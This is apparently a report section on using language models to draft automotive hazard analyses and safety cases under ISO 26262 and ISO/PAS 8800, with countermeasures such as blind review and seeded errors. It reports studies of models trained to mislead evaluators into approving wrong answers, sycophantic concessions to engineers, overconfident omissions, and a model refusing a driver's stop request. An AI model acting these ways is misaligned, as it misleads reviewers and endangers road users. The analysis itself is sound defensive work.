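Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked at what such training does to the people who check the answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely improved correctness, but the evaluators approved more of the output, including more of the wrong answers:

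| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

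Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training set-up had serious flaws. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for a correct answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

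Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary preference tuning makes a model misleading. They are still relevant to safety reviews, because the table compares approval of wrong answers only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators caught fewer errors when the text was more persuasive, regardless of what had made it more persuasive.

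### What newer studies find

Preference tuning may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three tests on each family, and in all nine comparisons the model's sycophancy score before preference tuning was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, other preference-tuned models wrote many of the example answers used in the earlier stage, so the sycophancy could have come from those answers.

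Raters also differ in how much they like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, and much of that lead came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the lead was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers.

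In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and compared the effect of a hint in the question with that of an objection after the answer. Models that had completed only the first stage of training already followed hints, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give in to objections came mostly from later training, and part of it arose before preference tuning. When a user wrote "I think the answer is X" before the question, with X a wrong option, the fully or partly tuned models followed the hint on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came after the model's answer, they switched on 61–100%.

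These were small models, but larger and newer ones have the problem too. In the multi-turn conversations of *FIGS* (2026), GPT-6-Astra was sycophantic 27.4% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. The rates fell to 8.2% and 24.9% when the researchers added standing instructions to hold a position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions, while staying warm towards the user.

A carmaker cannot assume that such rates apply to its own work. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, but on 1.8–5.5% in the other categories. A model that rarely gives in on general knowledge might still do so on questions about controllability.

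### Hints, omissions and guesses in a HARA

A controllability rating is a choice among four options, much like the questions in Yao and colleagues' tests. An event with exposure E3, severity S3 and controllability C2 is ASIL B. An engineer under time pressure might ask the model to rate the controllability of such an event and add that any driver would cope with it. If the model follows the hint and answers C0, the event drops to QM. Even if the model answers C2, the engineer can object.

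Such objections will mostly push ratings down, because a high rating creates work that a QM rating does not. Suppose engineers object to 100 ratings as too high and are right about 50 of them. A model that gives in 80% of the time, regardless of who is right, will correct 40 ratings and make 40 others wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that right and wrong concessions look the same from the outside. In the file, the engineer and the model appear to agree on all 80 changed ratings, and a later reader may mistake this for two independent opinions.

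A model may agree too readily with an engineer even if the engineer doesn't hint at the answer they want. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the query increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A company assistant that knows an engineer's role and past projects might have a similar effect, though the study used invented people and claims unrelated to car safety.

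A missing hazard is harder to notice than a wrong rating, because there is nothing on the page to question. A table with 40 well-written entries looks complete even if a forty-first is missing. Preference tuning won't reliably correct this, since raters penalise only the omissions they notice.

Models may also leave out uncertainty. For example, a document may omit that a C1 rating depends on the driver watching the road, or that an exposure rating is a guess because nobody has traffic data for that situation. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Later training had greatly raised these probabilities without a matching improvement in accuracy.

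Before choosing a model, a safety team should therefore test how often the model guesses when it lacks the information to answer. The team should also let the model answer "unknown", because a form that requires a rating in every cell encourages guessing.

### When the reviewer catches less

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 HARA entries and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 10 in the document. If the text is so fluent that the same reviewer catches only 60%, 20 remain. The model has made no more mistakes than before, but its style has changed the detection rate:

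remaining errors = errors in the draft × (1 − detection rate)

A model that makes fewer errors can still leave a safety document no safer. If a new version cuts the errors from 50 to 25, but its smoother text lowers the share that reviewers catch from 80% to 60%, 10 errors remain, as before.

The change in this example is about as large as the one in Wen and colleagues' programming test, where the share of wrong programs that evaluators rejected fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. At those rates, reviewers would miss about 15 of 50 errors before the model's training and about 24 after it. Students checking programs for ten minutes differ from safety engineers reviewing a HARA, so this only suggests how large the effect could be. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so lack of effort does not explain the fall.

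If a team claims high error detection in its ISO 26262 tool rating because an engineer reads every entry, the claim depends on the rate at which the engineer catches errors. That rate may change with the next version of the model.

### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 touches on these problems under the heading of value alignment. Feakins and colleagues quote its definition, which requires an AI system's behaviour to match human values and "the expected human intent of the system". The definition leaves open whose intent counts when people disagree, as when an engineer wants a low rating but the company needs a correct HARA.

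Feakins and colleagues list five methods that the document suggests: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. Reward modelling turns raters' choices into scores, so it can increase sycophancy as well as reduce it. A carmaker learns little from a supplier's use of reward modelling without also knowing who the raters were, how much time they had and what they could check.

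A model supplier could correct the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse, but have not tested it in practice. The method requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a carmaker that buys a finished model usually cannot apply it. Feakins and colleagues make the same objection to reward modelling in general, because it takes a lot of resources and mostly happens at the AI company.

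Value specification is easier for a carmaker because it can be as simple as giving the model written instructions. Feakins and colleagues consider such instructions untested in safety-critical settings and cite other researchers who compare this kind of safeguard to "a fox guarding the henhouse". They also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for giving only a few short sections to value alignment, which many AI researchers consider essential to safety.

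In the driving experiment by Feakins and colleagues, the driver said "Stop here please", and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The model was one of the five assistants that Sharma and colleagues had tested. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as an alignment error. Refusing doubtful requests may be appropriate for a chatbot, but here it would have kept the car moving.

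The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword rule on only 57–70% of the commands. This figure doesn't measure the models' accuracy, because the rule itself makes odd choices, such as changing lanes when the driver says "Please speed up." The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 m. The slowest model once took 105 seconds.

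### Countermeasures and their limits

Blind review is the surest way to keep a model's prose from influencing a reviewer. The engineer rates each event without seeing the model's rating, and somebody then compares the two. This uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so a team might do it only for a random sample and for every event the model rated QM. The comparison does not reveal mistakes that the engineer and the model both make, or events missing from the model's list unless the engineer draws up a separate list first.

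To measure a reviewer's detection rate directly, a colleague can seed the draft with known errors before the review and then count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 40 out of 50, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 66% and 90%. At those rates, a draft with 50 real errors would still have between 5 and 17 after the review.

The planted mistakes also have to resemble the model's own. A deleted hazard or a missing caveat is harder to spot than a severity rating that contradicts the text beside it. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. Somebody has to remove every planted error afterwards, or the test will make the document worse.

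Neutral prompts reduce the pressure on the model to agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research by Dubois and others in which sycophancy rose when users made a statement instead of asking a question, and rose further when they spoke with conviction. It is therefore better to ask "Which controllability rating applies, and why?" than "This is C1, isn't it?" Even naming an option can influence the answer. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a sentence that merely mentioned one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a sentence saying that a professor recommended it. A target ASIL in a supplier's specification might also act as a hint, so the team should remove it before giving the document to the model.

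Standing instructions like those in *FIGS* would also help. A stricter, purely factual version lowered sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed more often to acknowledge the user's feelings, which matters little in a HARA. None of this corrects the mistakes a model makes without any pressure.

A second model can check the first. It should preferably be given only the facts of each event, because the first model's answer would influence the second's. If the second model independently caught half of the 20 errors that a reviewer had missed, 10 would remain. But the two models may have learned from much the same text and may therefore make some of the same errors, in which case more than 10 would remain.

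Having the second model pick the best of several drafts is riskier, because it may pick the most convincing one. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of a set of common misconceptions, and had the reward model behind Claude 2 choose among them. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

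The checking model's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with rules that played those values down. A checking model should therefore look for specific errors, such as a rating that contradicts the described speed and distance, instead of judging whether the analysis is good overall. The team can test it with the same seeded errors as the human reviewer. They should also count its false alarms, because engineers who get too many may stop reading the warnings.

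## Could the standards accept safety documents written by a language model?

None of the four standards forbids a team from drafting its hazard analysis or safety case with a language model, and none has rules written for that use. The team has to justify the model mainly under Clause 11 of ISO 26262, the general procedure for software tools. That procedure works well when someone can easily check the output, as with a formal proof, but badly for a hazard analysis, where the worst error is a missing hazard.

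### Where the rules for AI stop

ISO relates ISO/PAS 8800 to a set of usage levels from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The full text of that report is also an Indian standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The examples in this table are illustrations for a car:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to brake |
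| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for signs of a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | See below |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decision-making by the function | See below |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy crossings, so the emergency brake has less to do |
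| D | Not part of a safety function, and isolated so that it cannot affect one | A music assistant that runs in a sandbox |

ISO says its guidance is relevant wherever developers could foreseeably give the AI a safety requirement, because the AI either performs a function in the car or serves as a safety mechanism. These uses correspond to levels A1, A2 and C. A requirement such as "detect stop signs within 80 m" makes sense for a network in the car but not for a model that writes documents.

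A company might still argue for level C, since a bad HARA affects the brakes indirectly. But ISO/PAS 8800 covers only AI in production vehicles and gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. Level D fits even less well. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) claims level D for a model that shows plant operators where leaking hydrogen may spread, because a separate, conventional system handles the emergency shutdown. A HARA has no such backup, since the safety goals come from the HARA.

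That leaves level B, which covers AI used during development. Validas places AI agents there, in B1 if they influence code or tests that enter the product and in B2 if they only assist engineers. The technical report instead bases the distinction on whether the function under development can make automated decisions. A model that drafts the HARA for an automatic brake would therefore be B2 according to Validas but probably B1 according to the report.

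The choice matters little because the report treats both the same way. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. The report concentrates on safety functions, which engineers design after they have identified the hazards, so it has little advice on using a model to help identify hazards. It offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469* by Nemko, a testing and certification company.

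Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements but isn't finished. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions" and is meant to be used with the applicable safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the specification as a committee draft in October. The new ISO 8800 series is unlikely to set such requirements for carmakers, because the scope that ISO registered in October 2026 again covers AI installed in vehicles and does not mention tools.

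### Rating four uses

Under Clause 11, a team rates each use of a tool by impact (TI) and error detection (TD) to get its confidence level (TCL). LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises companies to do this explicitly for each AI workflow instead of assuming TCL1. No standard gives ratings for language models, so the ones below are a judgement:

| Use of the model | Impact | Error detection | Confidence level |
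|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a finished HARA and checking its links | TI2 | TD1, if an ordinary program compares the results | TCL1 |
| Drafting a HARA for expert review | TI2 | TD3, unless engineers also look for missing hazards independently | TCL3 |
| Acting as the sole reviewer of a safety case | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Writing proofs that a separate program checks | TI2 | TD1 for errors in the proof | TCL1 |

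Even formatting is hard to rate as TI1, because a language model that moves a HARA into a new template writes the table again and may turn a C3 into a C2 or skip a row. A short program that compares every rating before and after would catch both errors. A program can also check that every event with an ASIL has a safety goal. The model is useful for the harder job of judging whether the goal fits the hazard, but if nobody else checks the fit, the detection rating goes back to TD3.

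*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. A database stores the links from each requirement to its implementation, verification, evidence and ISO clause, while language models read documents and draft entries. According to the paper, using a language model alone carries a risk of invented content that is unacceptable for certification.

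A model that drafts a HARA can cause a fault in the car even though none of its output runs there, because an event wrongly rated QM gets no safety goal. That makes it TI2. An expert has a fair chance of noticing a wrong rating on the page, which might justify TD2, though ISO 26262 gives no percentages for these levels. An expert is less likely to notice a missing hazard, because nothing on the page points to it, so the rating is TD3 unless the team searches separately for omissions. The team has to use the rating for the error it is least likely to catch, which results in TCL3.

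A model that is the only reviewer of a safety case is in the same position as the 50-line script that computes a network's accuracy, because nobody is left to notice what it misses. Adding a human reader afterwards may help less than expected. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), slides from a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical systems, warns that false negatives from an AI reviewer can make people complacent.

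Formal proofs are the best case for using a language model. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. For example, a language model could try to prove that a program never crashes with a memory error. A wrong attempt would do no harm, because the checker would reject it. The team has to trust the checker, which is TI2 and needs qualification or a second checker. That is feasible because the rules of logic, like the C language, have a written specification.

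The checker cannot check whether the proved statement is the one the engineers need, so people would have to read the statement that the model proved. The proof might hold only if the program runs in a single thread and the input stays below a set size. Car software that runs in several threads would need a different proof. A model might also change the program to make the proof work, and the carmaker would have to review such changes like any other change to its code.

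Formal checks on a language model's output can miss a dangerous fault. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the code of an emergency brake and describes it as a sequence of events. One ordinary program checks that every signal in the description exists in the car's signal catalogue, and another applies rules to the sequence, for example that braking must come after the detection of a pedestrian. The paper illustrates the method with three faulty programs, including one that accelerates when it detects a pedestrian. The rules apply to the description, not the code, so that program would pass if the model wrote "brake" where the code accelerates.

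### Trying to qualify a hosted model

Suppose a carmaker wants to rely on a model's HARA drafts without checking them for every kind of error. The model is preference-tuned, and an AI company runs it on its own servers. At TCL3, the carmaker has to qualify the model for this use by one of the four methods in Clause 11.

Confidence from use requires a record of the same tool doing the same job under similar conditions, and ISO 26262 accepts that record only for the version that was used. An AI company may replace or withdraw a hosted model several times while a carmaker develops one car. The carmaker could negotiate a fixed version, but the record would still be poor evidence. A compiler error often causes a visible failure that somebody reports, but nobody can report a missing hazard they haven't noticed, so a hundred HARAs could all omit the same hazard without drawing a complaint.

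To evaluate the development process, an assessor would need to see how the AI company chose its training text, what instructions it gave the people who rated answers, and how much those people could check. AI companies rarely show customers these records. The assessor would also need a suitable standard to judge the process against. ISO/IEC TS 22440 might eventually help. However, a well-run process could still train a model to write HARAs that look better than they are if the raters could not recognise a missing hazard.

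Validation is more promising because the carmaker can do it without the AI company's help. The carmaker has to show that the model meets its specified requirements, but a tester can check a requirement like "list all the hazards" only if somebody already has the complete list. Ratings are easier to test. To claim with 95% confidence that the model wrongly rates fewer than one in 1,000 ASIL events as QM, testers would need to see it rate about 3,000 such events without making that mistake. Even with the prompt that led them to drop fewer hazards, the models in the SAFARI tests dropped 149 of every 1,000, so they are far from passing.

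This is harder because a model's outputs vary. ELISA's slides list the lack of reproducibility as a conflict with what ISO 26262 expects of safety-critical activities. If a model leaves a certain hazard out of one draft in ten, there is still a 73% chance that three test runs in a row will all include it. Some settings make the outputs more repeatable, but the model may then leave out the hazard every time. Two teams of engineers would not write identical HARAs either, and the variation matters much less if people check the finished draft in full, since they only have to judge the text in front of them.

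The remaining method, development to a safety standard, is practically unavailable. The AI company would have had to write safety requirements before training and trace them through development, but most of the model's abilities come from text that nobody selected for hazard analysis. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* sets out qualification requirements for AI tools that could carry out the software part of ISO 26262 with very little human intervention. The paper describes its concept as mainly theoretical, without practical experience.

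A carmaker could avoid some of these problems with an open-weight model, which it can download and keep unchanged. In a thesis at the German Aerospace Center, *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, Zambou Zambou (2025) trained the small model Llama-3-8B to write safety cases from a system description and a safety analysis. The model produced arguments that matched the supplied material for three subsystems of an automated vehicle. But a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, had written the safety cases used as training examples, and keeping an unchanged copy of the small model still leaves the data behind both models undocumented. Zambou Zambou also warns that larger projects may reveal inaccuracies that the limited tests did not.

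For drafting, this leaves the route through TCL1, in which the carmaker distrusts the model and catches its errors by other means.

### Three breaks in the rules

The standards do not describe the following three problems. They are inferences from how the rules fit together.

Many later tests can catch a compiler's errors, but an error in a HARA determines what those tests cover. Suppose a language model drafts the HARA for a pedestrian brake and leaves out phantom braking, where the car brakes for people who are not there. The engineers then write a safety goal only for missed pedestrians. They make the network more sensitive, which cuts its miss rate from 7% to 3% but makes phantom braking more frequent. The network still passes every test derived from the HARA. The safety case has the same gap, because it argues that the team has dealt with every hazard listed in the HARA. A team can therefore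 use later tests to justify a good detection rating for a compiler, but not for a tool that writes the HARA.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers of a stop-sign detector to keep evidence of how they built and checked their datasets. A language model that rates the risk of a missed stop sign needs no such records, even though its rating affects how strictly ISO 26262 applies to the detector. If the model rates controllability C0 instead of C3, an event that would have been ASIL D becomes QM.

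Nobody documents everything the engineers in a HARA workshop have read, but their employer can check their qualifications and experience and ask them to defend a rating in front of colleagues who know the car. The imbalance does little harm as long as such people check every rating the model gives, but it becomes serious when they start to accept its ratings by default.

Reviews only remove errors that the reviewers do not share. If a draft has 50 errors and three reviewers each independently miss 20% of them, 0.4 errors remain on average. If all three ask the same model whether the ratings look right and accept its answer, they may miss the same errors, and up to 10 remain. Even reviewers who never use a model may share some of its blind spots, because both have learned from the same textbooks and published examples.

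### Road tests and human mistakes

A hazard that the HARA misses can still be found. ISO 21448 requires a search for unknown dangerous scenarios, partly through test drives, which do not depend on the HARA's list. This is a good answer to the phantom-braking example, because testers would almost certainly notice within 10,000 km if a car braked for no reason once every 1,000 km.

It is less convincing for rare malfunctions, which fall under ISO 26262. Suppose the HARA omits a fault that occurs once in 100 million hours of driving. A hundred test cars, each driven for 1,000 hours, would together have about a one in 1,000 chance of experiencing it. A million customers' cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would experience it about three times a year. Field data would reveal the omission, but only after people had faced a danger that the manufacturer never analysed. If the team also used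 the same model to list scenarios for ISO 21448, that list might have the same gap.

A stronger reply is that people write flawed HARAs too. In the SAFARI project, two engineers who checked existing entries disagreed on about a tenth of them. Nobody has shown that engineers miss more hazards when they start from a model's draft than from an empty table. If they miss fewer, a carmaker that rejects such drafts on principle makes its cars less safe.

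But human mistakes differ from one company to the next, while a popular model could repeat the same mistakes at every company that uses it. If 20 carmakers each have a 5% chance of overlooking a certain hazard, on average one of them will overlook it. If their teams work independently, it is practically impossible for more than half to overlook it. If all 20 rely on the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model always misses the hazard, there is a 5% chance that all 20 overlook it. The average is the same, but if every carmaker overlooks the hazard, none would learn of it in time from a competitor's recall.

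### Who reviews the document and who answers for it

ISO 26262 has a safeguard against authors approving their own work. After engineers verify a HARA for completeness and consistency, Part 2 of the standard requires a confirmation review, in which a reviewer judges whether the document provides sufficient and convincing evidence that it contributes to functional safety. The reviewer of a HARA must come from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over the product's release. This rule applies at every ASIL, and the review includes the QM ratings. For a safety case, the required independence rises with the ASIL.

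A language model cannot replace this reviewer, even if it is well qualified as a tool, because the standard assigns the review to a person. It could help the reviewer look for contradictions, but the standard defines independence by organisation and reporting lines. An engineer at the carmaker and an assessor at an outside firm therefore count as independent even if both paste the HARA into the same model and repeat its answer. Companies could close this gap themselves by having authors and reviewers use different models and recording which ones they used.

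Responsibility stays with the company and the people who sign the documents. Tetteh and colleagues reflect this in the instructions for their hazard-analysis tool. The model must rate its confidence in each item as high, medium or low, give its reasons, and mark every standard it cites for checking by a person. It may not claim that the analysis meets regulatory requirements, and it must recommend expert review. These rules are sensible, but a model's own high confidence rating is weak evidence that an item is correct.

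LHP says that AI-generated documents do not count as safety-case evidence by default. It reports that assessors who use Automotive SPICE, a scheme for judging how carmakers and suppliers develop software, now ask who or what wrote a document, what evidence shows that it is correct, and where its trace begins. A log of the model and its prompts shows what wrote the document. Evidence that it is correct requires somebody to have checked it, which a signature alone does not prove. For example, a reviewer who approves 1,000 HARA entries in an eight-hour day spends less than 30 seconds on each.

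### When a draft could pass

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built a Hazard Identification Tool in which engineers lead the analysis and the model works in restricted steps, with checkpoints and standard output formats. The institute considers a single prompt such as "list hazards" unsuitable, because the results are often inconsistent and hard to trace or review. A carmaker could go further and accept a model's draft under these conditions:

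- The team fixes the model's version and keeps the prompts, the input documents and the unedited draft.
- Ordinary code creates an entry for each function, type of malfunction and driving situation, and looks up the ASIL from the three ratings.
- Engineers write their own list of hazards before they see the draft.
- Engineers rate every event that the model calls QM, and a random sample of the others, without seeing the model's ratings.
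- A colleague tests the reviewers with planted errors, including deleted hazards, and repeats the test when the model changes.
- The confirmation reviewer does not use the model that wrote the draft.

A team that met these conditions and measured a high detection rate could reasonably argue for TD1, and therefore for using the model at TCL1 without qualifying it. If the reviewers caught only some of the planted errors, the team would have to either add checks or accept a higher TCL, in which case qualifying the model would be as difficult as before.

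So much checking could use up most of the time the model saves. Suppose engineers need ten minutes for each of 1,000 events when they write a HARA by hand, or 167 hours in total. With a model, they spend three minutes reading each entry, which takes 50 hours. The model rates 600 events QM, and the engineers rate those and a sample of 40 others blind, which takes 64 hours at six minutes each. Writing their own hazard list takes another 20 hours and the test with planted errors 15. The total is 149 hours, a saving of about a tenth. Skipping the blind ratings would raise the saving to about half, but it would remove the engineers' main protection against events being wrongly dropped from the safety process.

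These times are invented, and a team with few QM events would save more. But the objection is largely right for hazard analysis, because checking whether a list is complete takes much the same thinking as writing it. Proofs are different, because a program can check in minutes a proof that an expert might need months to write.

Engineers can also write the HARA themselves and then ask the model what they have missed. If the model misses a hazard, the HARA is no worse, and a useless suggestion only takes time to reject. This use could even be TI1, as long as nobody treats a lack of suggestions as evidence that the list is complete. It saves no writing time, but it may find real gaps, as even the old GPT-3.5 did in Gohar and Lutz's test on a drone's safety case.
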